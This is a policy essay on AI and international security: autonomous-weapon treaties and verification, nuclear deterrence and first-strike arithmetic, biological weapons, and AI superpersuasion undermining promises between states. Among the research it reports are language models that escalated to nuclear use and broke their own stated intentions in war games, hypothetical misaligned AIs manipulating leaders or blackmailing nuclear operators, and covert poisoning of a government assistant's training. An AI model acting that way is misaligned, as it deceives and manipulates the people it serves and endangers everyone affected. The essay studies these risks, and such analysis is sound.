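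Under the final text, experts will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether to make it binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided over the conference, called this a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

Supporters of a ban could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as they did for anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions. The United States, Russia and China never joined either one, so a similar treaty on autonomous weapons might do little to restrain the states most likely to fight a large robot war.

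The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, whose current version dates from January 2023. It doesn't ban the weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must review some systems before development and again before use. In June 2026 Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, but by late September it had not published a new version. Because a president can order the directive rewritten within months, it can't do much to reassure other governments. Legislation would be harder to reverse, and a Senate panel has approved rules on autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

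China has supported a very narrow ban on autonomous weapons. In a working paper submitted to the UN talks in 2022, it separated "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from "acceptable" ones. It defined unacceptable weapons as lethal, free of human control throughout their mission, impossible to stop once launched, indiscriminate in their effects and able to learn beyond what their makers expected. Few armed forces would want such a weapon, so this ban would leave almost all useful autonomous weapons legal.

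More recent Chinese statements have often been general. In October 2026, for example, China called at the United Nations for stronger multilateral arms control (*China urges stronger arms control cooperation*, China Daily, 2026). The head of the UN's disarmament research institute has urged Washington and Beijing to discuss AI in warfare directly (Yang, *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*, 2026).

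### Why a ban on autonomy is hard to check

Arms control has usually relied on what inspectors can measure. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Fujimoto and Benz explain that inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads.

No instrument can do the same for a drone's software. A drone might wait for a pilot's approval during an inspection and choose its own targets a day later, after an update that takes minutes to install. Even full access to the software might not show whether the drone can choose its own targets. Fujimoto and Benz point out that researchers don't yet understand how neural networks work well enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept.

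Watching the weapon in combat doesn't help much either. A drone that keeps searching for targets with no link to its operator is clearly acting alone, but a working link doesn't prove that anyone is using it. Governments also disagree about what to look for. Noah Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

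These difficulties matter because a state that secretly kept autonomous software ready would have drones that could fight through jamming, while a state that obeyed the ban would not. In the repeated version of the AI race, restraint lasted only if each side could discover cheating before the cheater benefited. Under a ban on autonomy, a state might first get clear evidence of cheating in a battle that the cheating helped its rival win.

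Ferguson thinks a treaty banning lethal AI drones would be unwise, because it would need universal compliance that nobody could reliably verify. States could instead limit the number, size or range of their robots, whether autonomous or not. But small drones are easy to hide. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled more than 100 of them into Russia in lorries and used them to attack air bases thousands of kilometres from the front. Satellites could count large robot ships and aircraft more easily, but limits on those would not cover the cheap drones that have done so much of the damage in Ukraine.

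## Would AI undermine nuclear deterrence or spread other weapons of mass destruction?

A state that can still destroy its rival's cities after suffering a nuclear attack doesn't have to trust the rival's promises. Even if the rival became much richer and built far more robots, it would still have a strong reason not to invade. If AI took away this second-strike capability, the weaker state could rely only on the rival's word.

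AI probably won't give any state a reliable way to disarm a major nuclear power in the next few years, although a very fast jump in AI capabilities could change that. Fear of such an attack could cause trouble much sooner. AI may also help more people make biological weapons, which are harder to deter with the threat of retaliation.

### Why retaliation can replace trust

In the earlier power-shift example, a declining state chose to fight a very costly war only when it expected its rival to destroy it later. If the declining state could always retaliate, it would no longer expect to be destroyed, and peace would be possible again.

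In *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, an essay in the 2025 Perry World House collection, Fearon compares great-power conflicts before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side could win even if it cared less about the outcome. Nuclear weapons made these conflicts more like auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weak state can win if it cares enough. North Korea has about 2% of China's population and 7% of the United States', but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade.

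The threat of nuclear retaliation protects only what a state would risk a nuclear war to keep. Few rivals would believe a threat to destroy cities over a tariff or an uninhabited island, so a state with better AI might still win such disputes against a nuclear-armed rival.

Tan, who modelled the decision to deploy AGI, also gives a formula for when a nuclear first strike would be worthwhile. Let *q* be the attacker's chance of destroying all its rival's weapons, *D* the damage from retaliation if it fails, and *I* the loss it incurs whether or not the attack succeeds. The attack is worthwhile only if the value of victory exceeds (*I* + (1 − *q*)*D*) ÷ *q*. If *D* is 1,000 and *I* is 10, that value must exceed 1,020 when the chance of success is 50%, but only 122 at 90% and about 20 at 99%.

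### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

An attacker can be likely to destroy any given weapon and still be very unlikely to destroy them all. Suppose a state has 100 warheads, and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 100 is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%.

| Chance of destroying each warhead | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
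|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

Missile defence would improve the attacker's odds. If interceptors stopped 90% of the warheads that survived a strike that was 95% effective, the chance that none got through would rise from 0.6% to 61%.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that each warhead's survival is independent of the others', which isn't true of real arsenals. A single submarine can carry up to 200 warheads. If the state kept its 100 warheads on five submarines, and the attacker had a 95% chance of sinking each submarine, the attacker would have a 77% chance of destroying all the warheads.

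One breakthrough could also work against every weapon at once. Suppose the attacker has malware with a 50% chance of blocking all launch orders. If it fails, the attacker still has a 95% chance of destroying each warhead. Each warhead is therefore 97.5% likely to be out of action. If the outcomes were independent, the attacker would have about an 8% chance of stopping all 100 warheads. Because the malware affects them all together, the chance is just over 50%.

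A shared flaw can ruin an attack in the same way. An attacker might estimate a 99.9% chance of destroying each warhead, but also a 10% chance that its sensors have been following decoys. The risk of decoys lowers its chance of complete success from 90% to 81%, and if the sensors did follow decoys, dozens of warheads might survive instead of one or two.

Keeping nuclear weapons on several kinds of launcher is the best protection against a single breakthrough. The United States has them on submarines, in underground silos and on bombers, so a method that exposed every submarine would still leave the silos and bombers. Britain relies entirely on submarines and would have no other nuclear weapons to fall back on.

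### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argued in a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* essay that AI is unlikely to end nuclear deterrence. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, they described three ways to undermine a second strike: destroy the weapons before launch, stop the order to launch them, or shoot them down.

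Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, the ocean is vast and noisy, and modern nuclear submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided with each other. AI could help find them by combining faint evidence from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites that look for surface wakes. Shanahan warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that a reliable way to locate submarines could erode a state's confidence that it could retaliate.

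Winter-Levy doubts that AI will make the oceans transparent enough to track submarines. Watching even part of the oceans would take an enormous number of underwater drones, most of which can't stay out for long. A navy could also jam sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Fearon passes on a suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could, if necessary, keep missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

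States may still gain a temporary advantage. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. But even then, the United States could not have destroyed the whole Soviet arsenal at once.

Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks, which are probably more vulnerable to AI than submarines. Satellites and other sensors collect more data than human analysts can examine, and software could learn to recognise the trucks from photographs of military parades. But many countermeasures are cheap. Lalwani mentions hanging netting over roads and building decoys, neither of which requires advanced AI. An attacker also has to know where every truck is at the same moment.

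### Missile defence and command systems

A land-based missile takes roughly 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. In that time, a defender must detect it, predict its path and hit it while it travels at about 20 times the speed of sound, perhaps with hundreds of others on their way. Winter-Levy cites a possible cost of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

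AI could help tell real warheads from decoys, but decoys are often much cheaper than interceptors. Even a perfect shield against missiles wouldn't stop nuclear weapons delivered by other means. Fearon thinks Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, partly because it is concerned about American missile defence. He adds that a desperate state could smuggle small nuclear bombs into its rival's cities in advance.

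Attacks on command systems are harder to assess. Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks the most plausible way for AI to threaten a rival's command network, because they might disable early warning or delay the order to retaliate. The American command network contains more than 150 systems, and some are already vulnerable. But states build many backups into their networks, and some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, to be opened if the commander concludes that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country.

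An attacker also can't test its malware on a rival's real nuclear network, because the rival might notice and conclude that an attack had begun. Fearon considers this lack of testing a problem for every kind of disarming strike. Thousands of steps would have to go right the first time, and no AI system could reliably estimate the odds. Widespread hacking might discourage attacks, because generals who suspect that an enemy has compromised their systems can't be confident that a complex operation will work.

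Fearon recommends separating nuclear command networks more strictly from outside computers. That wouldn't help if AI could brainwash or blackmail the people who run those networks. He admits he has no answer to this, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the world's five biggest problems.

### Could AI make a first strike affordable?

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) is more alarmed, arguing that the main obstacle to a disarming strike has always been cost, not physics. By the mid-2030s, AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to design and build. The leading state could then afford large fleets of radar satellites and underwater drones, and tens of thousands of interceptors in space. More accurate missiles could also carry smaller warheads, which would reduce the expected deaths from millions to tens of thousands and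 perhaps make leaders less reluctant to attack.

The argument depends on how much each side must spend to counter the other's next weapon. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender can't keep up. Pimpale forecasts a tenfold drop in the interceptor's price, which would only make it as expensive as the missile. Pimpale also imagines the price falling to $100,000, but that would be a hundredfold drop.

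Even a tenfold drop would be hard to achieve. Pimpale cites the accounts of two rocket companies, which spend 49% to 69% of their money on research and administration. Even if they eliminated all of that spending, they would have to reduce production costs by 68% to 80% to cut total costs tenfold. Pimpale does expect components to become cheaper. For example, a device that tells a satellite which way it is facing can cost more than $100,000, although its physical parts may cost only a few thousand.

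These calculations make Pimpale's scenario look less likely by the mid-2030s, but they don't rule it out. Robots that build other robots could cut production costs much further. A state may also believe it could gain from an imperfect strike. Winter-Levy explains that many academics see little point in destroying 90% of a large arsenal, because the remaining weapons would still devastate the attacker. But the US government has long held that losing two cities would be far better than losing 20. If it used AI to try to limit its losses in a nuclear war, Russia and China might fear a first strike long before a perfect one was possible.

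Much depends on whether AI improves faster than states can adapt. Rivals would see a huge missile defence system being built and could respond over several years. But they might not notice if the United States suddenly became much better at analysing intelligence it already had. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that a jump from human-level to vastly superhuman AI within weeks or months could change their conclusion. They still think untested plans and slow bureaucracies would make leaders hesitate.

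States could agree to remain vulnerable. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), in which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed MAIM, cites the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited American and Soviet missile defences to preserve mutual deterrence. But the United States withdrew in 2002, when it no longer thought the treaty served its interests. Pimpale doubts that a state with a large lead in AI would sign a similar treaty, because only its rival would gain.

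### How fear alone could do harm

A state that fears a disarming strike has good reason to build more weapons. If an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each warhead, it has a 37% chance of destroying every warhead in an arsenal of 100, but only a 5% chance in an arsenal of 300. But the 200 extra warheads are also useful for a first strike, and a promise to use them only in retaliation won't reassure a rival.

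No treaty has limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces since New START expired in February 2026. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) finds that nuclear-armed states are responding to growing risks by investing in deterrence instead of cooperation. The United States plans a much larger missile defence system, called Golden Dome, and France plans to enlarge its arsenal. These decisions have many causes besides AI.

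A frightened state could also adopt launch on warning, which means firing its missiles when sensors report an attack, before any warhead lands. This makes a disarming strike harder but leaves the state vulnerable to false alarms. If a warning system gave one convincing false alarm every ten years and a real attack came once in a thousand years, about 99% of the alarms would be false. A government that launched at every alarm would almost certainly start a nuclear war by mistake.

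In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system set off a false alarm when it registered reflected sunlight as American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the alarm was false and reported it as a malfunction.

*Against racing to AGI* warns that states would have to take more ambiguous evidence seriously as disarming strikes became more feasible. Winter-Levy describes similar trade-offs in other precautions. Trucks that drive faster are harder to target but more likely to crash. Giving junior officers the power to launch protects against an attack on the leadership but makes an unauthorised launch more likely.

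Fearon doubts that a leader would plan a first strike just because AI had made it more likely to succeed. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. Like the gunslingers, both might prefer to leave each other alone, but neither could safely wait.

AI could start a nuclear crisis by accident. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), American and Chinese experts warned that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, one government might have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked it.

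### Will humans keep control of nuclear launches?

Nuclear retaliation has a commitment problem. Once an attack has destroyed a country, retaliating would kill millions of people in the attacking country without undoing the destruction, so the attacker might hope that surviving leaders would choose not to retaliate. A machine that launches automatically would remove that choice.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, argue that automated launch could make explicit nuclear threats more credible. Rivals may be more likely to believe a threat if no human can stop the launch, but then nobody can correct a false alarm. The Soviet Union built a system known as Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to ensure retaliation if an attack killed its leaders, though accounts differ on whether officers in a bunker still had to give the final order.

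Most nuclear powers reject full automation, at least in public. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists statements in favour of human control by the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. It lists none by Israel or North Korea, the other two nuclear-armed states. The United States repeated its commitment in May 2026, and Russia said the same year that human judgement plays "a decisive role" in its nuclear forces.

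In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later Donald Trump and Xi agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Lawder and Chiacu 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither government has explained how this will work (Udinmwen 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

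These pledges are probably sincere for now, since few leaders want to give a machine the power to start a nuclear war. But the Arms Control Association reports that states have not agreed on definitions, and that the major nuclear powers are not discussing how to enforce the principle. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to it, because automated launch might appeal to weaker states that were falling behind. Those states would have the strongest reason to break their promise when their rivals most needed to rely on it.

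A state could also keep its promise while letting AI do almost everything except give the order. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's analysis over one's own judgement, especially under stress. A president with six minutes to decide might have no practical way to question what the software reported. A more useful agreement would also cover the AI systems that detect attacks and recommend responses.

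### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Recent experiments give some idea of how AI advisers might behave. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both players announced their intentions and secretly chose an action from a list of 30, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The game sometimes replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one to imitate an accident, and the opponent could not know it was unintended.

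Claude reached or passed the level of tactical nuclear use in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear attacks were much rarer. Gemini deliberately chose one, and GPT-5.2 launched two because the accident rule replaced the less extreme nuclear options it had chosen. Eight of the 30 actions were concessions or forms of surrender, but no model chose any of them, even when losing.

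The models' promises were least reliable when the stakes were highest. At low levels of conflict, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time. Once a crisis turned nuclear, most of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced. GPT-5.2 was usually restrained in games without a deadline, but it crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in every game with one. Its opponents expected its earlier restraint to continue, and some lost as a result. Payne notes that the games with deadlines also differed in other ways, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

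Models recommended nuclear use far less often when asked for a single decision. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, varied the countries and wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers. Almost all of these were threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

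When asked the same escalation question five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. Three of the eight models chose nuclear options more often when the researchers added sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike.

The two studies measured different things, which may explain much of the gap. In Payne's games, a crisis could build up over many turns and each model was trying to beat an opponent, while Jensen and colleagues asked models for one recommendation at a time. Neither study shows what a government's own system would do, especially with human officials checking its advice. But both suggest that a few reassuring tests would not convince a rival that an AI adviser was safe. Fujimoto and Benz note that no current method can verify that an advanced model won't make decisions that cause catastrophic escalation.

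### Biological and other weapons

Fearon thinks AI is more likely to threaten national security by spreading weapons of mass destruction than by making a disarming nuclear strike possible. He is most worried about biological and chemical weapons, but thinks AI might also make nuclear or radiological weapons easier to obtain.

AI could make weapons of mass destruction easier to develop by giving more people access to scientific expertise. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), which drew on workshops with more than 300 participants, warns that a system that helps a researcher analyse biological data might also make harmful experiments easier. It also found that leading AI systems still performed unevenly in May 2026. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the 2025 Perry World House collection, predicted that AI would dramatically lower the barriers to developing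 biological weapons by 2027.

The danger of mass death grows with the number of people able to cause it, even if very few want to. Suppose one capable group in a thousand would use a biological weapon. The chance that at least one group would do so is about 1% with ten capable groups and 63% with a thousand. Threatening to retaliate may not deter such groups, because they have no cities to lose and their victims may not know who attacked them.

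States have more reasons for restraint. Fearon mentions the fear of retaliation, international agreements and the difficulty of keeping a disease away from one's own population. But a state that lost confidence in its nuclear weapons might look for another way to threaten its rival, and a state without nuclear weapons might want a cheaper substitute. Biological weapons would be a poor deterrent, though, because a secret weapon can't deter anyone and a state that revealed one would be admitting that it had broken international law.

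The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological weapons but has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it on a huge scale. A state that already has such weapons may refuse to give them up because it can't tell whether its rivals have done the same. Research on vaccines and other defences makes it even harder to tell, since it can look much like work on weapons. AI could make cheating harder to detect if it let a smaller team do the same work, leaving less for foreign intelligence agencies to notice.

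The United States and China share an interest in keeping such weapons away from terrorists, because an epidemic could spread to both countries. That should make it easier to agree on limits for AI that could help terrorists than on limits for military AI. But the same capabilities are valuable for medicine and industry, and limits in two countries would achieve little if a company elsewhere publicly released an equally capable model.

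The Federation of American Scientists recommends delaying and restricting broad access to AI capabilities that favour attackers, securing AI models, and improving public health plans. Better disease monitoring and faster vaccine production would protect a country whether or not its rivals kept their promises. A rival might still worry that a country able to vaccinate its whole population quickly was preparing an attack, so sharing the vaccines would help.

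## What would superpersuasion do to promises between states?

A treaty lasts only as long as enough of the people in power want to keep it. An AI system that was very good at changing minds could therefore undo a treaty even if the military balance stayed the same. Such a system could also make rivals less likely to believe an honest government's promises.

Superpersuasion is an AI system's ability to change people's beliefs or choices far more effectively than the best human persuaders can. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares it to an intelligent adult's ability to talk a child into something bad for the child. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* argues that AI will far exceed human persuaders within our lifetimes. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has predicted that AI will become superhuman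 at persuasion well before it reaches superhuman general intelligence. If Altman is right, superpersuasion could strain agreements between states before superintelligence changes the balance of power.

Unlike ordinary propaganda, which sends the same message to many people, a chatbot can answer each person's objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that a conversation with an AI model changed people's political opinions 41% to 52% more than a 200-word message written by the same model.

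Superpersuasion also differs from forgery because a superpersuader might say only true things, leaving experts no false evidence to expose. In October 1924, four days before a British general election, the *Daily Mail* published a letter, almost certainly forged, in which the Soviet official Grigory Zinoviev apparently urged British communists to prepare for revolution. The Conservatives won the election and dropped two treaties that the previous government had signed with the Soviet Union, although historians doubt that the letter decided the result.

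### How persuasive is AI now?

AI already out-persuades expert humans in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

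| Human persuaders | Average shift they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most of them later returned for two four-hour sessions with a tool for studying the AI that had beaten them, but the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

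In the fourth experiment, which used real money, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, those who had talked to an AI gave 21 pence more on average, and those who had talked to a professional canvasser gave 7 pence more.

AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When limited to human speed and length, the AI only tied with the coached debaters. This advantage might matter less in treaty talks, where diplomats have weeks to study each draft, than in a crisis that gives leaders only minutes to decide.

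In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on participants' attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, nor was any effect on donations.

Clark (2026) reported these results under the heading "Superpersuasion" in *Import AI 462*, but they fall short of the stricter definition used here. Of the participants who initially opposed the AI's position, 48% ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups. The AI therefore did much better than the humans but still failed to persuade most opponents. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that AI may not need to be much more persuasive than humans to disrupt politics, because its developers can already reach almost a billion people through chatbots.

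The earlier study by Hackenburg and colleagues was much larger, testing 19 AI models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect by as much as 51%, and telling it to rely on facts and evidence raised it by 27%. Tailoring arguments to each person added less than one point. About 40% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later.

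The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were rated accurate in fact-checks, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive set-ups, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion, because telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a newer chatbot persuaded people even though 95.7% of its claims passed the accuracy threshold. A government that relied on fact-checkers to protect its citizens might therefore find little to correct.

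### Talking a state out of its promise

A government could sign a treaty in good faith, and someone could later persuade it that the treaty was no longer worth keeping. The persuader could be a rival, a faction at home, a third country that wanted the other two to fight, or an AI system pursuing its own goals.

The experiments support one step in this argument, that AI can change people's views on public policy. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites similar results among voters in the United States, Canada and Poland, but notes that most work has used Western participants. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), every model tested on Americans' views about immigration was more persuasive than a short video of a human advocate, though this is a weak comparison because a video can't reply. The claim that AI could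 persuade a public or a cabinet to abandon a treaty is an inference.

A persuader would only need to make officials believe something plausible. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* gives the example of an AI that convinces a leader that a trusted adviser is secretly disloyal. An AI could also convince a president that inspectors were hiding evidence of a rival's cheating. Claims like these are sometimes true and are hard to check.

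The number of people who must change their minds also matters. Approving a treaty requires a two-thirds vote in the US Senate, but President George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty without a vote in Congress. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* identifies dictatorships as a particular concern, since an AI might need to persuade only one person.

Persuasion also favours those who want to break an agreement, because they can keep trying and need to succeed only once. If they had a 10% chance of success each year, the agreement would have a 35% chance of lasting ten years. Even persuasion that wears off within months could be enough, because a state that has left a treaty and started building the forbidden weapon may find it hard to go back.

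### Escaping the penalty for a breach

Some promises are credible because a leader would face an audience cost, a penalty at home or abroad for publicly breaking them. Suppose a leader would gain 10 by breaking a promise but lose 15 through voters' anger, and so keeps it. If AI could persuade voters that the breach was justified, and so cut the penalty by more than a third, to below 10, the leader would do better to break the promise.

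A leader's promise to a rival state could lose its value long before anyone breaks it. If the rival expects the leader to use AI to persuade voters to accept a breach, it has no reason to rely on voters' anger to deter one. Even a leader who would never use AI this way might have trouble proving it.

Here too, the evidence is partial. It shows that AI can shift opinions about policies, but not that it can persuade citizens to forgive a leader for breaking a promise, which is a different kind of judgement. The effect would also have to last until the next election. In the 2026 study most of the effect faded within ten months, so a government might have to keep persuading its citizens while its opponents used the same technology to remind them of the broken promise.

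According to *Demonstrating Restraint*, American voters probably wouldn't punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit. If so, superpersuasion would have little penalty to remove. It would do more damage to promises that voters care about, such as a pledge to defend an ally. Foreign governments would also be harder to persuade than voters at home, because they have their own advisers and reasons to object.

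### Reassurances that nobody believes

If AI could make any statement sound sincere, sincere statements would be much less useful as evidence. In the earlier example of a hidden weapons programme, the declining state attacked if it put the chance of a programme above about 26%. Suppose its estimate starts at 40%, and its rival then denies having a programme. Such denials sound convincing 90% of the time when they are true and 30% of the time when they are false. A convincing denial therefore lowers the estimate to about 18%, and the declining state doesn't attack.

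Now suppose AI helps the states that have programmes to sound convincing 90% of the time as well. The denial no longer carries any information, so the estimate stays at 40% and the declining state attacks. If its leaders hadn't realised how good their rival's AI had become, they would wrongly lower their estimate to 18% and might give a cheater time to finish its weapon.

People seem to be bad at spotting false claims in these conversations. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, how much participants thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate.

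*Verification Required* (2026) offers some evidence of how a listener might react, though it comes from a simulation in which one AI model tried to persuade another. When the rules let the persuader lie freely, it fabricated and exaggerated much more. The listener became more pessimistic and made worse judgments than when the information was more credible. Applying this result to governments is an inference.

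Leaders might also avoid talking directly to their rivals. If a conversation could persuade a president to act against the country's interests, advisers might treat a summit as a security risk and insist on written messages screened by their own AI. The two governments would lose one of the easier ways to reduce mistrust. Screening would also delay messages, and leaders might be afraid to use a hotline in a crisis.

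Rivals already discount each other's words, as Fearon pointed out, which limits the damage superpersuasion would do to promises between states. Governments that stopped believing reassurances could still rely on inspections or on acts that would be hard to fake. But these take time, and in a crisis that lasts a few hours, leaders may have only the other side's word to rely on.

### Winning control without weapons

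A state that could shape its rival's politics might get what it wanted while obeying every limit in an arms control treaty. In the early 1980s, for example, the Soviet Union supported campaigns against the deployment of new American missiles in Western Europe. If the campaigns had succeeded, they would have removed a military threat without the Soviet Union conceding anything. NATO began deploying the missiles in 1983 despite the campaigns.

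A superpersuasive AI might succeed where those campaigns failed. It could help elect a friendly government or convince a rival to abandon its own AI programme. A state that feared this might see a rival's lead in AI as a threat to its independence, even if its own nuclear weapons were safe, and this could give it a motive for a preventive attack. No government has yet used AI to gain this kind of control over another, so this part of the argument is speculation about much stronger systems.

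Limits on large AI projects might not prevent superpersuasion. In a 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues gave a small open model a second AI that picked its most persuasive replies. The small model's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. The researchers note that many small models can run on a laptop. Inspectors who counted chips in data centres could therefore miss a persuasion programme.

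Known campaigns are still much more modest. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described one run by Russians and another that appeared to come from Iran. The Russians had set up a fake research centre in Latin America and hired local staff who apparently did not know who they were working for. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the main aim was to damage Ukraine's reputation, although some of the work seemed meant to influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. The operators used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of their false claims spread widely enough to prompt official denials.

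The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and pitched articles about the conflict between Iran and the United States. OpenAI found nearly 100 of these articles, published or republished by about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost two million followers on Facebook. The operators also used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments, but few people seem to have noticed the comments.

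Much of the AI's work was clerical. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) reports that the Russian operatives used the chatbot to update their bosses. OpenAI thought both campaigns closely resembled complex operations from before AI, with some of the work made easier. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) finds that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but that it remains unclear whether they change public opinion. OpenAI's account is therefore good evidence that states want to use AI for influence and can get false stories into circulation, but not that they can redirect another country's policy.

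In June 2026 OpenAI reported that operators in China had tried to inflame American debates about data centres by exploiting real worries about energy prices. A successful campaign of this kind could slow American AI development without a cyberattack or a missile strike. OpenAI found no sign that the messages spread much beyond the operators' own accounts. The company has an interest in the subject because it needs data centres. Exaggerated fear of foreign influence could also cause harm, since officials might dismiss residents' sincere objections as Chinese propaganda.

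### Would it work on guarded officials?

The participants in these experiments were paid to discuss subjects on which they had little at stake, whereas an official deciding whether to leave a treaty has colleagues, intelligence reports and a career to consider. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among people who already knew a lot about the issue, at 5.4 points instead of 7.0. The persuaders were also strangers to the people they persuaded, but officials often take advice from people they have known for years.

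An AI would also have to reach the officials, which may become easier as governments adopt AI for their own work. An analyst who uses the same assistant every day might come to trust it, and a foreign state could try to corrupt the assistant's training so that it secretly served that state. Such an assistant would be a much more serious threat than a chatbot run by a foreign embassy.

People are also harder to persuade when they know someone is trying. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that a chatbot changed fewer minds when it disclosed its intent to persuade. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a short warning helped people resist, and *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that a model persuaded less when people thought it was biased. In *Train Yourself as an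 LLM* (2026), participants played the part of a language model in training. After this exercise, the odds that an AI would persuade them were about 42% lower, although the result was only just statistically significant.

By contrast, research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that labelling a message as AI-generated didn't make it less persuasive. Knowing a persuader's motive may protect people more than knowing the persuader is a machine. Diplomats already assume that a rival's envoy has an agenda, so they may be hard to persuade openly, but a hidden campaign avoids this defence.

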